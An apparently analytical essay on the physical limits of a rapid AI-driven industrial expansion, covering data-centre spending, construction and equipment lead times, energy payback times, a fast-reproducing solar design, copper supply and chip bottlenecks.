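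Recent spending on data centres shows how fast private companies can redirect money when they expect a large return. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. At that rate, spending would double every 15 months. Caballero estimates that the AI build-out would take about 2.8% of US GDP a year, a larger share than railways, electrification or the interstate highways averaged during their expansions.

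If investors put 2.8% of GDP a year into a fully automated industrial sector, the seeding formula with k = 3 and g = 0.6 gives a first doubling of total output after about seven years. A few companies could therefore start a transition without a government plan or a sharp rise in national saving, although it would take longer than Binder's central estimate.

Spending has probably grown faster than physical production, since part of the increase pays for higher prices when chips and electrical equipment are scarce. Data centres also buy from a narrow set of suppliers. In Binder's model, semiconductors make up about half the value of a data centre's capital, while construction and machinery account for about 7% each. The data-centre boom is therefore good evidence that investors would finance a robot build-out quickly, but weak evidence of how fast the machinery, metals and construction industries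 could respond.

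## How long factories, mines and power plants take to build

The time it takes to build new plants partly determines how quickly the machinery, metals and construction industries could respond. Owners first need a design and permits. They may then wait for made-to-order equipment from other firms before they put up the building and install the machines. Finally, they commission the plant, testing and adjusting it until it runs reliably.

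### Build times on record

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual example of fast construction. Tesla announced its deal with the city in October 2018 and broke ground in January 2019, according to International Business Times' *Tesla Releases New Photo Of Gigafactory 3 In China*. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports that going from permits to a finished plant took 168 working days, or nearly eight months. Binder gives the figure as 168 days, without "working", and takes about six months as best practice for large factories. By late October 2019 the plant was making whole cars on a trial basis while Tesla was still completing its manufacturing licence, Good Morning America reported.

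The figures for other assets mix records and estimates. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, averaged the construction times of 635 new chip plants. An engineer at one of Samsung's American chip plants adds details in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The investors' website Crux Investor reports averages for mines from the data company S&P Global. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates times for power lines, and NS Energy's *Bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades* reports an IEA survey on grid equipment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives ranges for data centres and the largest American power plants. The rows for individual power stations use dates published by Siemens, which built the Egyptian plants, and by the reactors' owners and regulators.

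| Asset | Permits and planning | Wait for equipment | Building | Commissioning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai plant | 3 months | – | 8 months | – | International Business Times, Bloomberg Businessweek |
| Car or robot factory, China | – | – | usually 10–12 months, 6–9 at best | included | Denain and Rivière |
| Car or robot factory, most Western countries | – | – | 2 years or more | included | Denain and Rivière |
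| Conversion of a US car plant | – | – | 6–10 months | included | Denain and Rivière |
| Chip plant | not counted | 12–18 months for the most advanced machines | 22 months to first production | 1–2 years to reach good yields on the newest chips | VerWey, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* |
| Data centre | – | about 6 months for chips | 1–2 years, 4 months at best | included | Epoch AI |
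| Mine | 14 years, including discovery | – | 2.3 years | included | Crux Investor |
| New high-voltage line | – | 2–3 years for cables, up to 4 for large transformers | 7 years or more for the whole project | included | IEA, NS Energy |
| Largest US power plants | – | – | 2–6 years | – | Epoch AI |
| Three gas plants, Egypt, 2018 | – | – | 2.3 years | included | Siemens |
| Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor, US, 2023 | 4 years | – | 9.6 years | 9 months | owner and regulator |
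| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 nuclear reactor, Japan, 1996 | – | – | 4 years | included | owner |

(A dash means that the source gives no separate figure.)

In Denain and Rivière's best case, a factory would take six months to build, about two months less than their main example, the Shanghai plant. Their case for conversions has a firmer basis, since Ford switched its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But a country can convert only the car plants it has, and it loses the cars they would have made.

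Chip plants take a long time to build everywhere. Japan, the fastest region in VerWey's data, averaged 584 days from the start of construction to first production, and South-East Asia, the slowest, averaged 781. Build times also depend on local conditions. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Plant size does not explain the difference, because China built 32 of the largest plants over the three decades and the United States built none.

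Most of the time between discovering a mineral deposit and producing from it passes before construction begins. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports an average of 14 years from discovery to production for 203 operating mines, and nearly 30 years for 29 that have not opened, mainly because of permits. S&P's averages imply about four years from the end of the engineering studies to first production.

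*From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reported that lead times had tripled since the 1990s. Part of that rise probably comes from how the mines were selected. The 2026 study covers only mines discovered and opened after 1990, and if the 2025 study did the same, a mine that opened in 1996 could have a lead time of at most six years.

### What delay does to growth

A short equation shows how much these delays matter. Let *a* be the yearly output of each dollar of capital, all of it reinvested, and let *T* be the time in years before new capital starts work. Ignore wear. Investors paid for the capital that starts work today *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gT*). The growth rate *g* must therefore satisfy:

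g = a × exp(−gT)

Because *g* appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be found by trial and error. If *a* is 0.8 and *T* is half a year, *g* is 0.594, since 0.8 × exp(−0.594 × 0.5) = 0.594. The table gives the resulting doubling times, along with those for economies whose capital is two or ten times as productive.

| Lag | a = 0.8 | a = 1.6 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 months | 5.2 months | 1 month |
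| 6 months | 14 months | 8.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months | 8.1 months |

Delay has little effect on the growth rate of a slow-growing economy. If *a* were 0.05, a two-year lag would lengthen the doubling time from 13.9 years to 15.2. In the first column of the table, the same lag makes the doubling time more than twice as long, because a fast-growing economy is much larger by the time its investments start to produce.

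Long construction lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Making capital ten times as productive cuts the doubling time by 90% when there is no lag, but by only 63% when the lag is two years. An economy already doubling every few months would therefore gain more from building faster than from improving its machines further.

*T* is shorter than the construction time because builders spend the money gradually. Binder estimates that the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction, so a factory that takes a year to build has a lag of roughly six months. This holds only if spending is fairly even. Years of prospecting and permit hearings add little to *T* because they tie up little capital, although they delay the first project.

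In a later calculation, Binder gave each industry its own construction lag, assuming that AI would eliminate regulatory delay and that builders would match the fastest times on record. At emergency utilisation, these lags reduced growth from 0.79 to 0.68 a year, lengthening the doubling time from about 10.5 months to 12. The result is close to his earlier one, but it assumes that today's exceptional projects become typical.

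### Starting many slow projects at once

Forethought's critics argued that an economy cannot double every year if a mine takes several years to build. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note, replied that builders can start many mines at once. If mines take three years and the rest of the economy doubles every year, mining can keep up by growing eightfold every three years.

This is correct, and the equation also shows that the economy in the first column still doubles in 22 months with a two-year lag. But Davidson's solution requires a great deal of construction to be under way at once. Builders would need seven mines under construction for every one in operation, compared with about one for every eleven at 3% annual growth.

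If builders spent evenly over the three years, the average dollar spent on a mine could have grown 3.4-fold elsewhere before the mine opened, so the mine in effect costs 3.4 times as much as capital that starts work immediately. An economy could bear that extra cost for mining, which Binder puts at about 1% of output. The burden would be far heavier for power plants and factory buildings, which make up much more of the capital stock.

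Building many projects in parallel adds no output for the first few years. Even if companies started a hundred mines on the first day, the economy would get no ore from them for over two years. Until then, it would have to rely on spare capacity, stockpiles, scrap and substitutes. The amount these could supply affects the first doubling much more than the later ones.

Rapid expansion also requires investors to pay for capacity far beyond current demand. Epoch AI doubts they would do this for computing. It expects companies to expand in stages, checking the returns before committing more. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. On that basis, a trillion-dollar computing cluster that current trends would produce around 2030 would arrive around 2035. The big technology companies' spending plans for 2026 show no such slowdown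 yet. A government could remove much of the risk by guaranteeing demand, as the US government did when it financed aircraft plants.

Projects that share a scarce supplier or site can't all proceed at full speed. Siemens built three gas plants in Egypt at the same time, with a combined capacity of 14.4 gigawatts, in little more than two years. But Egypt was only one customer of factories that supplied the whole world. If every country had placed such an order, most would have had to wait for turbines.

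New designs are another exception, because builders learn from the first plant how to improve the second. If they start eight at once, they may have to correct the same mistake in all of them. Mines have this problem more often than factories, because every deposit is different.

### Waiting in a queue and making the equipment

Binder distinguishes the time it takes to make a piece of equipment from the time a buyer spends in the queue for it. He estimates that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, even though buyers wait years for one. He counts only the three months when calculating his maximum growth rate, because he assumes an economy that already has enough transformer factories.

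The recent history of transformers supports him. According to NS Energy, the wait for large ones has doubled since 2021, to as much as four years. The time needed to make a transformer very probably hasn't doubled, so about half of the current wait must be extra queueing. Tesla's Shanghai plant had a 220-kilovolt substation in service by October 2019 (InsideEVs, *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Construction Progress October 18, 2019*, 2019), only a year after the company announced the deal.

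The distinction is harder to draw for more complicated machines. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny patterns with light. The Samsung engineer says these take four to five months to assemble and 12 to 18 months to deliver. Some of the difference is time spent in a queue, but suppliers also have to grind the optics and make other specialised parts before assembly can begin. Binder includes time for producing inputs, but for most manufacturing he uses one to three weeks, which seems too short for parts like these.

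Queues also cause delays during the transition. Suppose transformer makers build 100 a year and have orders for 400. A new customer waits four years, even though each transformer takes three months to make. If another 100 orders arrive every year, the makers must triple their output to clear the backlog in two years. To do that, they need more factories, which take time to build, and a reason to expect lasting demand. The IEA finds that manufacturers are adding capacity but remain uncertain about future orders and skilled labour. Robots might solve the labour problem, but manufacturers would still not know how many transformers they could sell in five years.

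Binder's transition model allows for such queues only roughly, because it averages transformers with other electrical equipment.

### How far construction could speed up

Binder expects robot crews working around the clock to finish a large factory in three to six months. The longer hours alone make this look possible, because a crew that works 168 hours a week instead of 40 could in principle do two years' work in under six months if materials arrive on time and nothing else delays the work.

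*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on Flyvbjerg's data on more than 16,000 large projects, of which only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Average cost overruns were 120% for nuclear power stations and 75% for hydroelectric dams, but 13% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition. Crews improve as they install thousands of identical solar panels, while a nuclear station is closer to a single huge custom-made object.

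The size of an overrun depends partly on how optimistic the plan was. Flyvbjerg's data are therefore a reason to distrust forecasts that factories could be built in three months, but they do not establish a minimum construction time. They also suggest that an automated economy would do best to build from standard modules.

American construction has not become more productive as technology has improved. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Errors in price statistics do not seem to explain the decline, because the number of homes built per worker also failed to improve. Cheap robot labour would make low output per worker matter less. But half a century of better machinery and design software did not solve the industry's problems, so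 more intelligence might not solve them quickly either, particularly if those problems come from permit rules or from splitting each job among many small firms.

Reactors built in other countries show that much of the delay is avoidable. Human crews in Japan built Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the first reactor of its design, in four years, less than half the time Vogtle 3 took. Building a reactor in one year with robots would require a much larger reduction, which no comparable record supports.

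Some processes would take as long for robots as for people. The Samsung engineer's example is concrete, which often needs about a month to reach full strength. In practice this delays construction little, because concrete gains most of its strength in the first week or two and builders can keep working while it hardens. They can also cast parts elsewhere in advance.

Chip yields, the share of chips that work, are a more serious case. Engineers cannot fully simulate how thousands of production steps affect one another, so they have to process real silicon wafers, find the faults, adjust the machines and try again. Binder puts one pass through an advanced plant at 90 days. A new process usually needs one to two years, which is only enough time for four to eight passes in sequence, although plants can run many experiments in parallel. AI could speed up the analysis between passes and choose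 better experiments, but each pass would still take months. A plant that copies a proven process exactly needs much less of this trial and error, so a rapid build-out would lose less time if it kept to established chip designs.

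## Energy supply as the slowest part to expand

Electricity is the slowest industry to double in Binder's transition model, taking about four years, partly because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. By his figures, American electricity generation has about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, while manufacturing has $2 for each dollar of value added and less for each dollar of sales.

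Longer operating hours would help utilities less than construction, because utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 of the week's 168 hours. About a quarter of their capacity is idle on average, but they need much of that spare capacity for the hottest and coldest days. Other industries also can't avoid an energy shortage by switching to a substitute. A factory that runs short of copper can often use aluminium, but every mine, smelter and data centre needs energy.

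### What China and the United States are building

China is the best recent example of a large power system growing quickly. It ended 2025 with 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity, 16.1% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). That implies a net gain of about 540 gigawatts. The United States added 53 gigawatts, including batteries, which was its largest addition since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). (The EIA is the US government's energy statistics agency.)

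The Chinese figures below come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) and The Sun Daily's *China's renewable energy boom sets new record in 2025* (2026). The American figures come from the EIA, some of them as reported by Electrek (2026), and exclude rooftop solar.

| Gigawatts added in 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 27 |
| Wind | 119 | 6 |
| Coal and gas | about 93 | 1 (gas up 5.7, coal down 4.4) |
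| Grid batteries | not included | 15 |

Capacity figures overstate the growth in electricity supply because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines often stand still. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind and solar capacity therefore produces roughly a third as much electricity as a gigawatt from other sources. If wind and solar are weighted accordingly, China's ability to generate electricity grew by about 10% in 2025, a rate that would double it in seven years. Binder's four-year doubling would require growth of 19% a year, nearly twice that rate.

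In summer 2025, the EIA reported that American developers planned to add 64 gigawatts of generating and storage capacity that year. They finished about five-sixths of it. For 2026 they planned 86 gigawatts, of which half was solar, more than a quarter was batteries, and only 6.3 gigawatts was gas.

Data centres are the fastest-growing large users of electricity. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% from about 415 in 2024, while total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

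The increase in electricity use that the IEA expects from data centres by 2030 is not large for the world to supply. If the solar panels China installed in 2025 average an eighth of their rated output, they will produce about 345 terawatt-hours a year, three-quarters of that increase. But a data centre needs steady power at one site, often within two or three years, and solar panels in China can't supply data centres in the United States.

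### Shortages of equipment, workers and permission

Many American developers have therefore turned to gas turbines, and manufacturers can't keep up with demand. Worldwide orders reached about 103 gigawatts in 2025, 72% more than in 2024, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Some large turbines now take more than five years to arrive, and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months.

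Orders and reservations at the American manufacturer GE Vernova rose from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. In October 2026 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*. He later forecast at least 150 by the end of 2027, which would fill the company's production slots through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The company plans to make 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, and Strazik sees no need to invest more to meet current demand.

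The company has so many orders that it could presumably expand faster if it wanted to. But demand could fall, as it did after an earlier American gas boom. Developers added 57 gigawatts of gas plants in 2002, nine times what they planned to add in 2026. A turbine maker that had built enough factories to supply that boom would have had too many when it ended.

Transformers are scarce too. In mid-2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie quoted in the National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply fell 30% short of demand that year. Only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis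 over energy roadblock* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect acute shortages of grid equipment by 2030. American utilities planned to invest almost 50% more in 2025 than in 2020, so lack of money is not the main cause of the shortage.

A lack of skilled workers contributes to these equipment shortages. Turbine makers told the Oak Ridge workshop that they need more people in precision casting, coatings and repair. Capable robots could eventually do this work, but the work depends on the kind of unwritten know-how that Cotra and Lee disagree about. Turbines also need scarce metals such as rhenium and hafnium, which extra workers would not provide.

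Permits and grid rules cause further delays. The IEA finds that applications from data centres are straining planning systems and that connections to the grid are slow. Developers apply for some projects they will never build, and they often request larger connections than they need at first. Grid companies therefore struggle to tell which lines and substations are worth building.

The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours gas, estimates that AI will require 75 to 100 gigawatts of new American generation by 2030, mostly from gas. At the rate planned for 2026, developers would add only about 25 gigawatts of gas plants from 2027 to 2030. The center's *The Rise of AI* attributes most of the delay to institutions and regulation. That explanation fits power lines better than turbines, because faster permits would not shorten a five-year wait for manufacturers to deliver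 turbines.

Some data-centre builders avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, although satellite images show that only about a fifth of the planned American projects have started clearing land or building. Without a grid to fall back on, an owner has to install 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, which adds to the demand for turbines. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* concludes that going off-grid can avoid permit and connection delays but not equipment shortages.

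Government policy could also make equipment scarcer. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment, and any limits on imports would leave buyers more dependent on American factories that already can't meet demand.

These shortages mainly slow the first doubling, because manufacturers could eventually build more turbine and transformer factories. The energy needed to build new energy supply limits growth for longer.

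### Energy payback time

The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to deliver the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make, starting from raw materials, and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days. If its owners used all the electricity to make more panels, the number of panels would grow by 10% a day and double in just under a week. An economy running on these panels could not keep growing faster than that, even if everything else were free:

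maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

Today's large solar plants take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. An economy that ran entirely on them and doubled every year would have to use 69% of its electricity to build more power equipment. China's solar capacity grew 35% in 2025, which by the same calculation would take about 30% of its solar output. China can sustain this partly because more than three-quarters of its electricity comes from other sources.

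Binder extends the idea to other industries by asking how long each takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, counting what its suppliers use. For example, steel mills need steel, and machine tools make machine tools. He compares today's economy with one in which electricity from current types of solar plants has replaced fossil fuels.

| | Today's energy mix | All solar electricity |
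|---|---|---|
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback time, electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

Assuming emergency utilisation, the economy could double in about seven months with fossil fuels but would need 17 months with solar. The fossil-fuel doubling time is shorter than the 0.79 years in Binder's earlier work because he now leaves out capital that exists only to serve human workers.

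With fossil fuels, energy supply is barely slower to reproduce than machine tools. Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5. Energy limits growth more with solar, because a panel built to last 25 years takes nearly all its energy at the start, while a gas plant uses most of its energy as fuel while it runs. This upfront energy use makes little difference in an economy growing at 3%, but a fast-growing economy has to use this year's output to build for next year's much larger demand.

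The solar figure may still be too high, because a grid powered only by solar would need a lot of storage. Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of batteries would not be enough.

### How far fossil fuels could carry the expansion

An expanding economy could avoid the solar slowdown for a while by burning more oil, gas and coal. Oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil burned so far went into making today's buildings, machines and roads. Building as much again, while continuing to run vehicles and heat buildings, would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times today's size would need at least 2,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains.

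Gas would last longer, because the world has used only about 16% of what it could recover. An economy five times as large would use about 300 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres, and one ten times as large would use about 675 trillion. Coal would not run out at any of these sizes, though miners would have to dig deeper. Companies can also turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, so an oil shortage would raise costs but not necessarily stop growth.

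Carbon emissions would damage the climate long before the coal ran out. If fossil-fuel use rose eightfold, the world would emit as much carbon dioxide in one year as it now does in eight. Binder expects this to force a switch to other energy sources, but it might not, because the damage would be spread over the whole world and many years, while the extra factories would benefit one country immediately. A government that feared a rival's build-out could burn coal through the first three doublings and deal with the consequences later.

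Nuclear power would avoid the emissions, but Binder considers it a poor choice for very fast growth because large reactors take so long to build. He considers wind and hydropower too limited in scale. He therefore looks for a way to make solar power reproduce itself much faster.

### A solar system designed to reproduce quickly

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel protects it from decades of weather. But if the economy doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help power the production of more panels. Binder designs every part of his system for one year of use.

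The panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell.

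Iron-air batteries would supply power at night. They charge by turning iron compounds into metal and discharge by letting the metal rust again. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but obtaining iron ore takes so little energy that iron-air batteries are still the better choice here. Aluminium cables would carry the power 1,000 km to its users.

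Each watt of steady output from this system takes 0.90 megajoules to build:

- 0.15 for the panels
- 0.57 for cables, converters and transmission towers
- 0.17 for batteries

A watt delivers 86,400 joules a day, so the energy payback time is 900,000 ÷ 86,400, or 10.4 days. Without long-distance transmission it falls to 4.3 days, and with 3,000 km of transmission it rises to 28 days. An economy trying to grow quickly would therefore put its smelters and factories close to the panels.

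The factories that make all this equipment need energy too. Binder estimates how long each kind of plant has to run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces metal embodying 62 terajoules a year, so it reaches that point after 16 days. Adding up 36 such processes gives an equation for the growth rate per day, g:

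10.4g + 154g² = 1

The first term is the share of all energy that goes into new panels, cables and batteries. The second is the share that goes into factories. The second term contains g twice because faster growth requires more factories and also requires their number to rise faster. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days.

Binder then allows for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories. The table gives his results for four versions of the system.

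| Design | Energy payback time | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to users, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to users, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Materials also have to travel between mines, smelters and factories. He finds that even if this causes a delay of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

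### How much depends on the design

Nobody has yet deployed perovskite tandem cells at scale. Binder assumes panels that are 25% efficient, while the best laboratory cells of this type reach 28%. Moisture damages perovskites, so the panels would need a very thin coating of aluminium oxide to survive a year outdoors. A catalyst in the batteries also has to last a year, but researchers have so far shown that it works for only hundreds of hours. Binder has a fallback for the catalyst that would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%, but he has no equally simple substitute for the panel.

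His construction times are even further from experience. He used an AI model, Claude, to estimate how big each factory would be and how long it would take to build. Most of the build times were two or three weeks, while the fastest large factories on record took about six months. Slower construction affects the result less than one might expect. If each factory took six months to build and used energy evenly over that time, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 33 days for the 1,000 km design with storage, or about seven weeks if each took a year.

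Binder also replaced his lightweight factories with the capital that American industry uses today. Not counting delays, this raised the doubling time from 13 days to 32. If construction also takes six months, the doubling time is roughly two months. The potential for fast growth therefore depends much more on the thin, short-lived power equipment than on lightweight factories.

If the panels, cables and batteries lasted only a year, replacing them would take only about 3% of the energy they produced. Land and handling could be bigger problems. Binder puts the world's current power use at 18 terawatts. Supplying that much from 1,000 km away would take about 680,000 square kilometres of panels, almost the area of Texas. Every year, robots would have to unroll that whole area of film and later collect tens of millions of tonnes of used film. The sunniest land is also often far from existing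 industry, which would make the shortest payback times hard to achieve.

The doubling times are limits on energy production alone. They assume the system uses all its electricity to expand, but a real economy would also need power for homes, robots, data centres and other factories. If those used half the electricity, the 13-day doubling time would become 21 days. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need longer supply chains and more complicated factories, and he has no comparable calculation for them.

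His design also allows for decades of engineering advances. AI might achieve these sooner, but at the start of a build-out the only solar panels available in large quantities would be ones that take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The first few doublings would therefore depend on those panels, fossil fuels, and whatever turbines and transformers manufacturers could deliver.

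## Minerals, chips and concentrated supply chains

Power equipment, robots and factories all need metals and chips, which could run short. There may be too little of a metal in the ground, or plenty of it but in rock so poor that extraction is very expensive. A few companies or countries may also control the supply and be unable or unwilling to sell more. Cheap robot labour would lower the cost of digging, but it would not create ore, and replacing a missing supplier would still take time.

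### How much copper is left

Motors, transformers and wiring all use copper, and miners have already extracted much of the best ore. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that mines produced 23 million tonnes worldwide in 2025 and that reserves total 980 million tonnes, enough for 43 years at that rate. Reserves include only what companies could mine profitably today. The Survey estimated that about 5 billion tonnes of copper remained in the ground in 2015, including 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits.

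People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that doubling the economy requires mining about the same amount again. The table's ore grades and capital requirements are Binder's, and the other two columns follow from his assumptions.

| Size of the economy | Extra copper needed | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
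|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

Mines crush the rock and separate out a concentrate that is about 30% copper, which smelters turn into metal. If the grade (the share of copper in the rock) halves, a mine must dig and crush twice as much rock, but the smelter receives the same concentrate, so its costs don't change. Binder assumes that mining capital rises in proportion to the amount of rock. Fizaine and Court (2015), whom he cites, found that grade had a weaker effect across 34 metals because they included smelting. On their figures, costs in the tenfold case would roughly double instead of more than tripling. Grades have already fallen from about 2% in 1900, but better machinery and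 methods kept copper affordable.

An economy ten times the size of today's could not use copper the way today's does. It would need 7.2 billion tonnes, far more than the survey's estimate of what is left, and the ore would contain only 0.15% copper, below the practical limit of about 0.2% for conventional processing. Binder acknowledges that his cost estimate probably no longer holds at this point. An economy five times the size of today's would use up about two-thirds of the remaining copper.

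The cost of producing copper would jump if ore grades fell below about 0.1%. In richer ore, copper forms its own mineral grains, which mills can separate from the crushed rock. In poorer rock, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals, and a plant would have to break those crystals down chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Geologists call this the mineralogical barrier. Nickel, zinc, gold and other scarce metals have one too, but iron and aluminium don't.

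Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium long before they reached the barrier. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large, which matters little in a pump but a lot in a robot's hand. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so the main constraint is electricity for smelting, which takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. If half a tonne of aluminium replaced every tonne of copper mined today, smelters would use about an extra 170 terawatt-hours a year, a little over a third of what data centres used in 2025.

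Most other metals are either more plentiful than copper or easier to avoid. In an economy ten times today's size, iron mining would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Nickel mining would need about four times as much, but the sea floor between Hawaii and Mexico holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the reserves on land. The world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for less than 20 gigawatts of one type of electrolyser (a machine that makes hydrogen from water), but another type uses no iridium.

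### Why expensive metals barely slow growth in Binder's model

Mining is only about 1% of output, as Binder notes, so even a large rise in its cost adds little to the cost of everything else. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests what would happen if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital. The maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.75 a year, and the doubling time rises from 10.6 to 11.1 months. If the same trend continued to a hundredfold increase in capital, as might happen at the mineralogical barrier, the doubling time would be about 14 months.

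These results show the effect of higher metal prices, but not of shortages. A cable factory that receives half its usual copper can make only half its usual cable, even if copper is a small share of its costs. According to the USGS, American industries that rely on minerals other than fuels produced $4.09 trillion of value in 2025, more than an eighth of the economy.

The 1% share also does not show how much mining would have to expand. The copper mined in 2025 was about 3% of the copper in use, enough for an economy growing at 3% a year. An economy that doubled every year would have to add copper at a rate of 69% a year, which would require 24 times today's mine output. That overstates the need, because 42% of the copper used in the United States goes into buildings, and an economy devoted to growth would build few houses. But even a third of that amount would be eight times today's output,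 and new mines take years to open.

Copper supply has not responded quickly to higher prices. The London price rose 6% in 2025, but world mine output stayed at about 23 million tonnes. Flanagan reports that American output fell 5% after equipment shutdowns and lower ore grades at several mines. In the first few years of a build-out, scrap and aluminium would therefore matter more than the size of the world's copper reserves.

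### How chip production could run short

Chip supply depends on far fewer companies than copper supply does. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The essay gives shipments as 65 a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another. The yearly figure is far more plausible, because 65 a quarter would bring in about $78 billion a year, roughly twice ASML's total revenue in 2025.

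ASML's most important customer is the Taiwanese company TSMC, which had 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. AI processors then need advanced packaging, which mounts the processor beside stacks of memory on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. Packaging was the main shortage in 2023 and 2024. TSMC told investors that it was doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, so packaging can probably keep up with an economy that doubles every year.

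In 2026 the shortage was in memory. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips. Micron, one of its three main makers, says it takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory. As manufacturers shifted production to it, ordinary memory became scarce too. This was raising the price of phones and PCs, according to Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026).

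In December 2025 Micron expected the shortage to continue beyond 2026. Its new plant in Idaho was not due to start production until mid-2027. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is raising $4.3 billion for an expansion that might ease the shortage sooner, according to the newsletter *The Semiconductor Supercycle*.

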